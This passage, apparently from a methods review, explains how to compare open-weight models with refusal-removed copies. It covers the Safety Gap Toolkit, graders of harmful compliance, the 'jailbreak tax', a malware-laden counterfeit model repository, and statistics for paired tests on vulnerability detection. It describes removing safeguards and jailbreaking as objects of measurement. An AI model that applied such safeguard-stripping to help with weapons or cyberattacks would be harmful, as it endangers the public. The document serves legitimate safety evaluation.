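Qwen's copy also had a different template file, but it produced exactly the same prompt as the original's, and the token counts matched for all 1,080 combinations of stock and week. Comparing hashes would have flagged both templates, but only checking the finished prompts could show that Qwen's difference was harmless and the other was not.

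Fafuła concludes that studies of community copies usually have such faults. Two cases from one research project are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but they are enough to justify checking the prompts in every study.

### Finding out what caused a difference

A matched pair can show that a copy behaves differently from its original, but not which part of the maker's work caused the difference. If copies from several makers all shift in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be the removal of refusals than one maker's choice of data or some extra step. This inference requires the copies to be independent, but people using the same automated tool may produce nearly the same model. The makers' poor records often make independence hard to check.

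Researchers can also make a control copy by changing the original's weights by the same amount as the real modification, but in an irrelevant pattern. If the control's outputs shift as much as the modified copy's, the effect may come from any change of that size rather than from the specific modification. Fafuła's study had no such control, so any edit of that size may have been enough to make the models more optimistic.

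Kaya used this method to study compression. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 points less often than the original. Compliance fell by an average of only 1.1 points in six control copies with random errors of the same size, which suggests that the specific rounding errors caused the larger drop. Individual controls ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a study with only one control could have found most of the same drop or even a rise. The three controls that reshuffled the real errors lost about half as much compliance as the 4-bit version, a smaller gap than the average implies. An automated grader supplied these figures, and in another part of the study it missed many replies that Kaya judged harmful.

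Running benign tasks on both models can expose off-target effects, but near-constant scores on general knowledge do not rule out damage elsewhere. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that removing refusals from four models typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5 to 30 percent in relative terms. Damage on that scale would make the safety gap look smaller than it is.

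Short answers can hide side effects that appear in longer text. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compared free-form replies from original and altered models to the same prompts. One language model described how the two sets of replies differed. Another used this description to try to tell whether the original or the altered model had written new replies. The researchers kept a description only if it worked better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions they tested.

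In one case, someone edited ten individual facts in Llama 3 8B. The model's answers to yes-or-no questions about its attitudes barely changed. In free text, however, the edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. The drift probably came from the edits, some of which concerned Albania.

The results still depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues also tested a model that its makers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They found no reliable differences from the original when they used prompts about personality and values, but found about ten when they asked the model to complete texts about people and other subjects. For a cybersecurity comparison, the benign set should therefore include harmless programming and analysis tasks as well as general questions.

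### Malicious code in downloaded models

A community copy can also endanger the computer that runs it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a counterfeit that the security company identified on May 7, 2026. The repository imitated Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had released in April to find and remove personal information in text. It copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but included a script that downloaded and ran data-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the instructions told users to run the malicious files themselves, and that Hugging Face had disabled access to the repository.

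The repository's popularity did not show that it was safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it reached the platform's trending list with more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believed these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". The company advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to assume the computer was compromised, disconnect it from sensitive networks and replace every password and access key stored on it. In a security laboratory, those keys may give access to many other systems.

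Researchers who download refusal-removed models face a risk similar to the one posed by the counterfeit, though it was not such a model, and they have fewer ways to check. Anyone can compare a supposed OpenAI model with the one on OpenAI's own page, but a hobbyist's modified copy has no official version. Hashes do not help much either, because they confirm only that a download matches the file in the repository, and that file may be malicious.

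The danger in this attack came from the accompanying scripts, which researchers rarely need. They can usually download only the weights, in a format such as safetensors that contains no executable code, and load them on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or keys. The configuration, tokenizer and chat template can come from the original developer if they fit the copy. Using the developer's files also protects against outdated templates like the one that spoiled Fafuła's first Gemma run.

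## Measuring refusal, ability and answer quality separately

Even when the two models are well matched, a low score on dangerous requests can result from refusal, lack of knowledge or unusable writing. Researchers therefore often measure three things in both models: how often the model tries to answer open-ended harmful requests (compliance), how many test questions on the same subjects it answers correctly (accuracy), and how well it answers harmless requests (quality).

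A model modified to remove refusals may comply with every request but lack any useful knowledge. It may also still answer multiple-choice questions correctly after losing the ability to write a clear paragraph. Researchers can detect that kind of damage with harmless requests, without grading dangerous answers.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that measures refusal, ability and answer quality before and after a model loses its safeguards. The researchers, who work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, write that an ideal test would give a model realistic dangerous requests and compare its replies with answers written by experts. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers, so they measured willingness and knowledge with separate sets of questions.

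The compliance test used 1,111 open-ended harmful questions: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. A language model wrote the questions from a list of topics, and a second model discarded those it classified as safe. Existing question sets dealt mostly with ordinary crime, and a model's answers to those are a poor guide to how it responds to requests about weapons of mass destruction. An automated grader called StrongREJECT then judged whether each reply complied.

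The toolkit measures accuracy with WMDP, a collection of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that includes WMDP-Bio. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are generally harmless. To exclude the few refusals, the toolkit ignores the written reply. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the toolkit compares only the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first token. If a model gives 90 percent to "I", the start of a refusal, 6 percent to B and 1 percent each to A, C and D, the toolkit records its answer as B. This method finds knowledge that a refusal would have hidden in conversation, but recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one.

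Claude 3.5 Haiku rates the quality of the model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. The team's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), describes this rating as independent of truthfulness, so a fluent wrong answer can score well. Trivia questions are also unlikely to reveal subtler changes, such as the shift towards optimism in Fafuła's stock predictions.

### Results by model size

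Dombrowski and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared each original with copies whose weights had been edited to suppress refusal and with copies retrained on new examples. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy by its compliance. The safety gap is the modified copy's score on this measure minus the original's.

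The table gives the biology results, with the original model's figure first and the modified copy's second. The modified copies are edited, except in rows marked "retrained", where the team had no usable edited copy and the figures are for a copy retrained to comply. The products and gaps are calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Quality | Product | Safety gap |
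|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.03 → 0.85 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.00 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.99 | 0.97 → 0.98 | 0.15 → 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (retrained) | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
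| Qwen 2.5 0.5B (retrained) | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.69 → 0.55 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.75 → 0.74 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.20 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.21 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.97 | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.65 |

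In every model except the smallest, accuracy barely changed while compliance rose, usually steeply. Bowen and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their small check on Llama 3.

Dombrowski and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the safety gap widens as models grow. Among the edited Llama copies, the biology gap falls from 0.73 at 8 billion parameters to 0.66 at 70 billion, because the larger original already complied with 18 percent of the harmful requests. An earlier 70-billion-parameter version, Llama 3.1, complied with 39 percent, and its gap was only 0.50. In cybersecurity, the gap rises steadily with model size, from 0.24 to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.51 across the four edited Llama copies in the table.

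The gap can also widen without the modified copy becoming more dangerous, for example when a developer improves the original's refusal training. Between Qwen's 1.5-billion and 72-billion-parameter models, the gap grew by 0.55, and about 60 percent of that growth came from the larger original refusing more often.

The gap is negative for the smallest Qwen model because the modification failed. The original already complied with 74 percent of the requests, and retraining made it worse on all three measurements.

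The quality ratings matter most for the retrained copies. Retraining Llama 3.1 8B to comply lowered its quality from 0.93 to 0.70, but the multiple-choice biology test did not detect this damage, as accuracy stayed at 0.73. Edited copies mostly kept their quality. Dombrowski and colleagues also retrained models on harmless examples, and the 8B Llama's compliance with biological weapons requests still rose from 0 to as much as 86 percent. A company that adapts a model for ordinary work could therefore remove its refusals by accident.

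Both families date from 2024 and are now old. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes two newer open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, as approaching the strongest closed systems. Dombrowski and colleagues also didn't test any models that their developers had trained to resist tampering. Their figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of what current models can do.

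### What the product can hide

In an invented example, an original model has an accuracy of 70% and complies with 10% of harmful requests, while its refusal-removed copy has an accuracy of 68% and complies with 95%.

original: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070

copy: 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646

safety gap: 0.646 − 0.070 = 0.576

The product, 0.646, equals the share of dangerous questions the copy answers both willingly and correctly, but only if the copy is equally likely to comply whether or not it knows the answer. Suppose a model's accuracy and compliance are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. The model gives correct answers to half of the questions if it complies only with those it can answer, and to none if it complies only with those it can't.

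If a model has accuracy a and compliance c on the same questions, the true share lies between a + c − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and c. This range is 0.63 to 0.68 for the invented copy and 0 to 0.10 for the original, so the gap between them could be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.68. The copy's range is fairly narrow because it almost always complies. The range for the edited copy of Llama 3.2 1B is much wider, from 0.23 to 0.56, and the product, 0.38, is only one possible value.

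These limits assume that both measurements use the same questions, but the toolkit uses different questions for each. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their product would be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP. Guessing also inflates the product, because a model that knows nothing and always complies would score 0.25.

An exact calculation is possible if researchers check the compliant replies themselves:

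share answered correctly = compliance × accuracy among compliant replies

This approach needs no assumption about how knowledge and willingness are related. But someone has to judge whether dangerous answers are correct, which Dombrowski and colleagues were trying to avoid.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, argue against combining such measurements into one number. They tested 12 hosted commercial models on chemical and biological topics. For each model they report knowledge, measured with multiple-choice questions; defence, or how well the model resists repeated attempts to bypass its refusals; and harm, or how usable its answers are when it complies. They always report harm alongside how often the model complies, because a severity score based on a few replies would otherwise be misleading. Across the 12 models, the correlations between knowledge, defence and harm were weak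 to moderate (0.33 to 0.56), so none of the three could replace another.

Part of their argument is that refusal, ability and answer quality have different units, so adding them would be meaningless. That objection doesn't apply to the Safety Gap Toolkit, which multiplies two proportions, but the multiplication does lose information. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 and compliance of 0.5 has the same product, 0.45, as one with an accuracy of 0.5 and compliance of 0.9. The two might pose similar risks in a hosted service. If the weights are public, the first is far more worrying, because anyone can remove its remaining refusals. Researchers who report the product should therefore also report accuracy and compliance separately.

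Jin and colleagues estimate expected harm, which depends on how often a model complies and how usable its answers are. Both figures come from the same replies, so the estimate avoids combining results from unrelated question sets.

### Deciding whether a model complied

Compliance rates depend on the grader. The simplest graders search for stock phrases such as "I can't", which worked reasonably well for older models like Llama 2. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) explains why this method fails on newer ones. Qwen 3 begins its reasoning the same way whether or not it will refuse, and the refusal may come more than a thousand tokens later. Another model, under attack, opened with "Sure" and then declined.

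Many researchers now use a language model to judge the whole reply. Winninger used two such judges, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral, which agreed 84 percent of the time. Neither was clearly better, so he reported both results as a range.

Whether 84 percent agreement is good depends on how often the judges mark replies as compliant. If each judge marks half the replies as compliant, the two would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, and 84 percent is a large improvement. If each marks 90 percent as compliant, as might happen with a refusal-removed copy, they would agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It would be 0.68 in the first case and 0.11 in the second. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends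 chance-corrected measures because raw agreement can mislead.

Judges can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 replies from open-weight models and finds that the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. The study probably makes judges look worse than they are in ordinary use, because people labelled only replies that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Many of the replies also came from attacks that distort a model's writing, and testing a refusal-removed copy requires no such attack.

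A judge's accuracy also changed with the model that wrote the replies, which matters more for paired comparisons. If a modified copy writes differently from its original, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's, and the measured difference in compliance will include those mistakes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that small changes in formatting or wording can shift a verdict, and that no judge it tested was reliable throughout. Having people label a sample of replies from both models would reveal an imbalance in the judge's mistakes.

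Some replies are hard for people to grade too. Winninger describes a small Llama model that was asked for help hacking a bank and wrote a script of placeholders and cheerful messages. The model complied, but the script was useless. He found no agreement among researchers on whether to count such replies as successes.

StrongREJECT gives a single score from 0 to 1 that reflects both whether a model complies and whether it gives specific, relevant information, so an empty answer scores low (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*). Combining the two is sensible for estimating harm but awkward for the Safety Gap Toolkit, which uses the grader to measure compliance alone. The edited Llama 3.2 1B's compliance score of 0.67 may have been lowered partly by vague answers rather than refusals. If so, multiplying that score by accuracy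 would count the model's limited ability twice.

Orgad and colleagues also disabled the weights that a model relies on to produce harmful answers. When they removed its ability to refuse as well, it often wrote incoherent text. Neither "refused" nor "complied" describes such a reply well, so graders should have a separate category for incoherent output.

Expert graders are the best check on an automated judge, and Jin and colleagues recruited three. The experts agreed closely with one another, but the judge gave scores 23.8 points higher than theirs on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm, on a 100-point scale. It ranked the replies in roughly the same order as the experts, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. Jin and colleagues therefore use it to rank models, not to measure absolute risk. In a paired comparison, the error would cancel out only if the judge overscored both models by the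 same amount.

### Fluent answers that are wrong

A model can comply with a request and answer it specifically and clearly, but still be wrong. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trained open-weight models to refuse hazardous requests as usual but, if someone removes their refusals, to give plausible answers with a critical detail wrong. The aim is to make those answers too unreliable to act on.

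He tested eight models from five families on chemical and biological requests, and seven met his preregistered success criteria. Across these models, a judge found a fatal flaw in 51 to 90 percent of the answers they gave after their refusals were removed. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models whose refusals had also been removed. By subtraction, at least one undefended model made fatal errors in at least 24 percent of its answers, so a compliant answer can't be assumed correct even when nobody has planted errors.

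The Safety Gap Toolkit would probably not detect this defence. The modified copy would comply, and its trivia answers should still read well. Its WMDP accuracy should stay the same, since Russinovich uses that test to check that the training has not removed knowledge. The product of the scores would be high even though most of the dangerous answers contained a fatal flaw.

Evaluators who do check the answers and find them wrong might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the model lacks the knowledge, when its developer has only trained it to withhold correct answers. Combining 64 of Qwen3-14B's answers to the same request recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3 percent of the prompts, and considerably more could be recovered from other models. Russinovich presents this training as a way to make misuse take more effort, and it fails if a version of the same model without it is already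 public.

### The jailbreak tax

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports early evidence that bypassing refusals can itself make a model's answers worse. Jailbreaks that made a safety-trained model more willing to answer forbidden questions also made a model without safety training, which had no refusals to overcome, worse at answering them.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the effect its name and found a way to measure it without grading dangerous answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless maths or biology questions whose answers were known, and then bypassed the refusals in eight ways. The tax is the share of accuracy lost:

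tax = (b − j) / b

Here b is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and j is its accuracy on the questions it answered after the bypass. Leaving refusals out of j keeps a jailbreak that often fails to stop refusals from looking like one that makes answers less accurate. It also means b and j can cover different questions. If the bypassed model answers mostly the easy ones, the tax will look too small.

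Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9 percent of a set of school maths problems. Under one kind of jailbreak, in which another language model rewrote the text around each question, it solved only about 8 percent, a relative drop of 91 percent. Retraining the model to undo its refusals reduced its accuracy only slightly. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on how someone gets past the refusals. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict the loss, and two jailbreaks that worked about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

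The effect also appeared with a commercial model's real safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues reworded maths problems to mention subjects such as bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them. Jailbreaks got it to answer, but its accuracy was up to 26 percent lower than on the same problems reworded around unicorns and magic potions. That comparison rules out unusual wording as the explanation.

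These results favour using a refusal-removed copy rather than a jailbroken original to estimate what a model can do, since the jailbreak may hide ability the model still has. Changing the weights can also lower performance, however, as the losses on reasoning tests in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* showed.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues found no improvement between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found a large improvement in Anthropic's Claude models. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five biology and science tests, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy and Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7 percent. The researchers work at Anthropic, but the result does not flatter the company, since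 it means that attackers lose less than developers might hope. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each jailbreak and test, so a less persistent user would lose more accuracy.

The newer result is the better guide to current systems, at least for multiple-choice questions. Across all the Claude models, the loss was 12.0 percent on WMDP-Bio, which mostly tests recall, and 21.8 percent on the test that required the most reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 percent on average. Security work often involves long tasks of this kind. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that researchers with access to models without refusals could measure the tax on genuinely harmful tasks in cybersecurity, where they can check the results reliably.

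## Analysing the difference, with vulnerability detection as the example

An original model and its modified copy will almost always score slightly differently on the same tasks, even if the modification had no real effect. A paired comparison, which compares the two models' results task by task, is more precise than comparing total scores for judging whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

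### How pairing narrows the uncertainty

In an invented test, an original model and its refusal-removed copy attempt the same 200 cybersecurity tasks.

| | Copy solves the task | Copy fails the task |
|---|---|---|
| Original solves the task | 60 | 8 |
| Original fails the task | 22 | 110 |

The original solves 68 tasks (34 percent) and the copy solves 82 (41 percent). The difference of 7 percentage points comes entirely from the 30 tasks on which the models disagree:

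difference = (22 − 8) / 200 = 0.07

Another 200 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error estimates how much the figure would typically vary from one set of tasks to the next. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance of a paired difference, which gives this formula, where s is the share of tasks on which the models disagree, d is the difference and n is the number of tasks:

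paired standard error = √((s − d²) / n) = √((0.15 − 0.07²) / 200) = 0.027

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference. Here it runs from about 1.7 to 12.3 points, so the copy probably does better on tasks of this kind.

A researcher who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate tests and add their uncertainties:

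unpaired standard error = √(0.34 × 0.66 / 200 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 200) = 0.048

This interval runs from about −2.5 to 16.5 points, so the copy may not be better than the original. Without pairing, each model would need about 640 tasks to match the precision of 200 paired tasks.

Pairing makes the estimated difference more precise because both models tend to solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones. An unusually easy set of tasks raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that shared rise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that even unrelated models usually agree to some extent on which questions are hard, so pairing almost always helps, and it requires no extra data. An original and its modified copy agree far more than unrelated models do.

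Researchers can also test the difference with the exact version of McNemar's test, which excludes the 170 tasks on which the models agree. If neither model were better, each of the 30 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, would then occur about 1.6 percent of the time (p = 0.016).

Some answers would differ even if the model had not been modified. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions, 1.3 percent of its answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8 percent.

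The number of disagreements also doesn't show whether a model has got worse. Two ways of running the same Llama model at lower precision changed similar shares of its results, 8.7 and 9.0 percent. Gains and losses cancelled out almost exactly in one, but accuracy fell by 0.79 points in the other, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00002).

### Repeated answers, related tasks and multiple tests

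Researchers often ask a model for several answers to each task. Five answers to each of 200 tasks make 1,000 answers but still cover only 200 tasks. *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing models, warns that treating them as 1,000 independent results makes the standard error too small.

Miller recommends averaging each model's scores on each question, then comparing the averages. In his worked example with 198 questions, taking ten answers from each model instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test would usually detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against making the model less random to get steadier answers, since this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variation between questions.

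The tasks may also be related to each other. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses 187 pairs of functions (short sections of a program) from PrimeVul, a collection of real security flaws and their fixes. The pairs come from 60 software projects, but three projects supply 42 percent of them. A model that handles one Linux kernel flaw well may do well on the others, so 26 Linux examples provide less information than 26 examples from different projects.

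Suppose the 200 invented tasks come from 40 projects, five from each, and the differences between the two models have a correlation of 0.3 within each project. The standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5, and the interval widens to between −0.8 and 14.8 points. The copy's advantage is no longer clear, and the exact test's p-value of 0.016 is too low because it also assumes independent tasks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping by passage tripled the standard error. Researchers can also resample whole projects instead of single tasks, as Fafuła did with weeks of stock predictions.

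A researcher who runs many tests is likely to find some differences by chance. If a modification changed nothing, 20 independent tests would still have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one result with p below 0.05. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests that gives 0.0025, which the invented result would not meet.

Kübler and colleagues describe ways to combine several benchmarks into one decision. Pooling all the disagreements works best when a modification harms every skill a little. Testing only the largest drop, with an adjustment for having chosen it from several, works best when the harm is confined to one skill. The largest-drop test may suit refusal-removed models, since they can lose reasoning ability while keeping their general knowledge.

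### Showing that two models are equivalent

A small test can easily miss a large difference between a modified model and its original. If researchers compare the two on a few harmless programming tasks and find no significant difference, that result alone doesn't show that the modification left programming skill unchanged.

Suppose that, of 200 harmless tasks, the original alone solves 16 and the copy alone solves 14. The copy scores 1 point lower, and the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.86). But the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −6.4 to 4.4 points, so the edit could have lowered the model's score by 6 points.

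An equivalence test can provide evidence that any difference is small. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains the usual procedure, which tests whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in each direction. At the usual 5 percent level, the models count as equivalent if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

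With a margin of 3 points, the invented result is inconclusive, because its 90 percent interval runs from −5.5 to 3.5. If the researcher ran 2,000 tasks and the proportions stayed the same, the interval would run from −2.4 to 0.4, and the models would count as equivalent.

The margin depends on how the researcher will use the result. A 3-point loss of programming skill hardly affects the estimate of what the safeguard was hiding if the refusal-removed copy beats its original by 40 points on dangerous tasks, but it matters a great deal if the copy is only 5 points ahead. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin in advance, because a researcher who has already seen the results can choose a margin wide enough to fit them.

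A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, and four models showed a significant difference between the languages. None of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, and the researchers had set a margin of 10, so they called the results "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent."

Evidence of equivalence can take a lot of tasks. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number needed to have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero:

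tasks needed = (2.49 × √s / margin)²

If the models disagree on 15 percent of tasks, as in the invented tests, a 5-point margin needs about 370 tasks and a 2-point margin about 2,320. Any real difference between the models increases the number of tasks needed.

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original. None came with a margin stated in advance or the item-by-item results needed to check the claim. In his collection of 1,707 comparisons, 145 compressed models had exactly the same accuracy as their originals, but 128 of those got different questions right.

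### Judging a vulnerable function and its patch

In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (September 2026), Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on vulnerability detection, the task of deciding whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Seven ran on companies' servers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2. The researchers ran the other 61 themselves, all open-weight models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters.

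The main test contained 1,000 pairs of C or C++ functions. Each pair consisted of a vulnerable function and the same function after its programmers had fixed it. The models judged each function separately, three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict.

Each pair of functions is one test item, which shows whether a single model can tell flawed code from fixed code. Both models in a matched pair, the original and its modified copy, judge all 1,000 items.

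A model can flag a function as vulnerable or clear it as safe, so each pair of functions has four possible outcomes. The last column gives the rates for a null model, an imaginary model that flags every function with the same probability p.

| Vulnerable function | Patched function | Outcome | Null model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Cleared | Correct | p(1 − p) |
| Flagged | Flagged | Both flagged | p² |
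| Cleared | Cleared | Both cleared | (1 − p)² |
| Cleared | Flagged | Reversed | p(1 − p) |

A null model that flags 80 percent of functions gets 0.8 × 0.2, or 16 percent, of pairs correct and reverses another 16 percent. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones. The result, which they call the net score, is zero for the null model whatever share of functions it flags.

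The share of correct pairs alone can be misleading. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got 20.7 percent of pairs correct, compared with 17.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. But Qwen reversed 11.2 percent and Claude only 1.9 percent, so Claude had the higher net score, 0.158 to 0.095. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25 percent of pairs correct on average, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models got, but it would also reverse 25 percent, for a net score of zero.

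For 37 of the 68 models, the 95 percent interval for the net score included zero, so the test did not show that these models could tell the two functions apart. Some of them may still be able to, since a small positive score would also fit many of the results.

The models were not guessing at random either. In 64 of the 68, the two functions in a pair received the same verdict more often than independent guesses would produce. GPT-5.2, for example, flagged both functions in 82 percent of pairs. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that the two versions of a function in each PrimeVul test pair share at least 80 percent of their text, and the models' verdicts seem to depend mainly on that shared code.

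### Eight refusal-removed copies

Eight of the models were copies modified to remove refusals, and their originals were also tested. The originals gave usable verdicts on at least 99.7 percent of pairs, so they were not refusing the task, and any change in the results is an off-target effect of removing refusals.

In the table, the original's figure comes first and the copy's second. F1 is a common score for detection tasks.

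| Model | Net score | Functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.096 → 0.069 | 40% → 16% | 0.496 → 0.300 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.122 → 0.127 | 57% → 43% | 0.589 → 0.530 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.205 → 0.219 | 66% → 57% | 0.658 → 0.635 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.155 → 0.191 | 61% → 36% | 0.619 → 0.530 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.044 → 0.027 | 46% → 36% | 0.501 → 0.437 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.003 → −0.027 | 95% → 96% | 0.657 → 0.647 |
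| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.001 → −0.010 | 87% → 90% | 0.636 → 0.639 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.127 → 0.004 | 70% → over 99% | 0.636 → 0.667 |

For seven of the eight copies, the net score moved by less than 0.04, so they could tell vulnerable from patched code about as well as their originals. Their default answer changed more, and the direction depended on the model family. The Qwen and Gemma copies called more functions safe. The Llama copies, whose originals already flagged nearly everything, barely changed. The gpt-oss-20b copy flagged both functions in 99 percent of pairs and lost almost all of its net score.

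F1 gives a misleading picture of these changes. It combines precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the functions in the test are vulnerable, so a model that flags every function has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The gpt-oss-20b copy has the same F1, calculated from its outcome rates, compared with 0.636 for the original. Judged by F1 alone, removing refusals would seem to have improved gpt-oss-20b and damaged Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose F1 fell from 0.619 to 0.530 even though its net score rose.

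The same problem appears across the whole study. Cichoń and Dmitruk ran the seven hosted models on six collections of function pairs, giving 42 combinations. F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both functions in a pair (a rank correlation of 0.86) and barely at all with how often it got a pair right (0.16).

The change in default answers still matters to anyone who uses the modified copy. The original Qwen3-4B flagged about 45 percent of the vulnerable functions, while the copy flagged about 20 percent. A defender who switched to the copy would get fewer false alarms but miss many more real flaws.

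It is also too early to call the seven copies equivalent to their originals. For Qwen3-4B, the published rates give an interval of about −6.8 to 1.4 points for the change in net score, treating the two models' results as independent. That is consistent with a modest loss as well as no change. Comparing the models on each pair of functions would probably narrow the interval.

The Llama-3.1-8B copy is the only one of the 68 models whose interval lies entirely below zero. It reversed about 45 pairs and got about 18 right, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.001. The simple correction for testing 68 models requires a p-value below 0.0007, so the result could still be chance.

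The gpt-oss-20b copy may have failed partly because of the required answer format. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked each model to begin with a one-line verdict and then explain it. Three other language models read the copy's full answers and agreed with its verdict line only 63 to 66 percent of the time. When the researchers scored the copy using those models' judgements instead of its verdict lines, the share of correct pairs rose from 0.6 percent to between 16 and 18 percent, not far below the original's 21.3 percent. The copy may therefore have kept some of its ability to analyse code, even though it opened almost every answer with "vulnerable". The copy's weights are also 16-bit, while OpenAI released the original in a mixed 4-bit format, so the two may differ in more than the removal of refusals.

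### Security-tuned models

Seven of the open-weight models had received extra training on security material. Their net scores ranged from −0.03 to 0.04, and three were below zero. The best general-purpose open model, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 0.205 without any such training.

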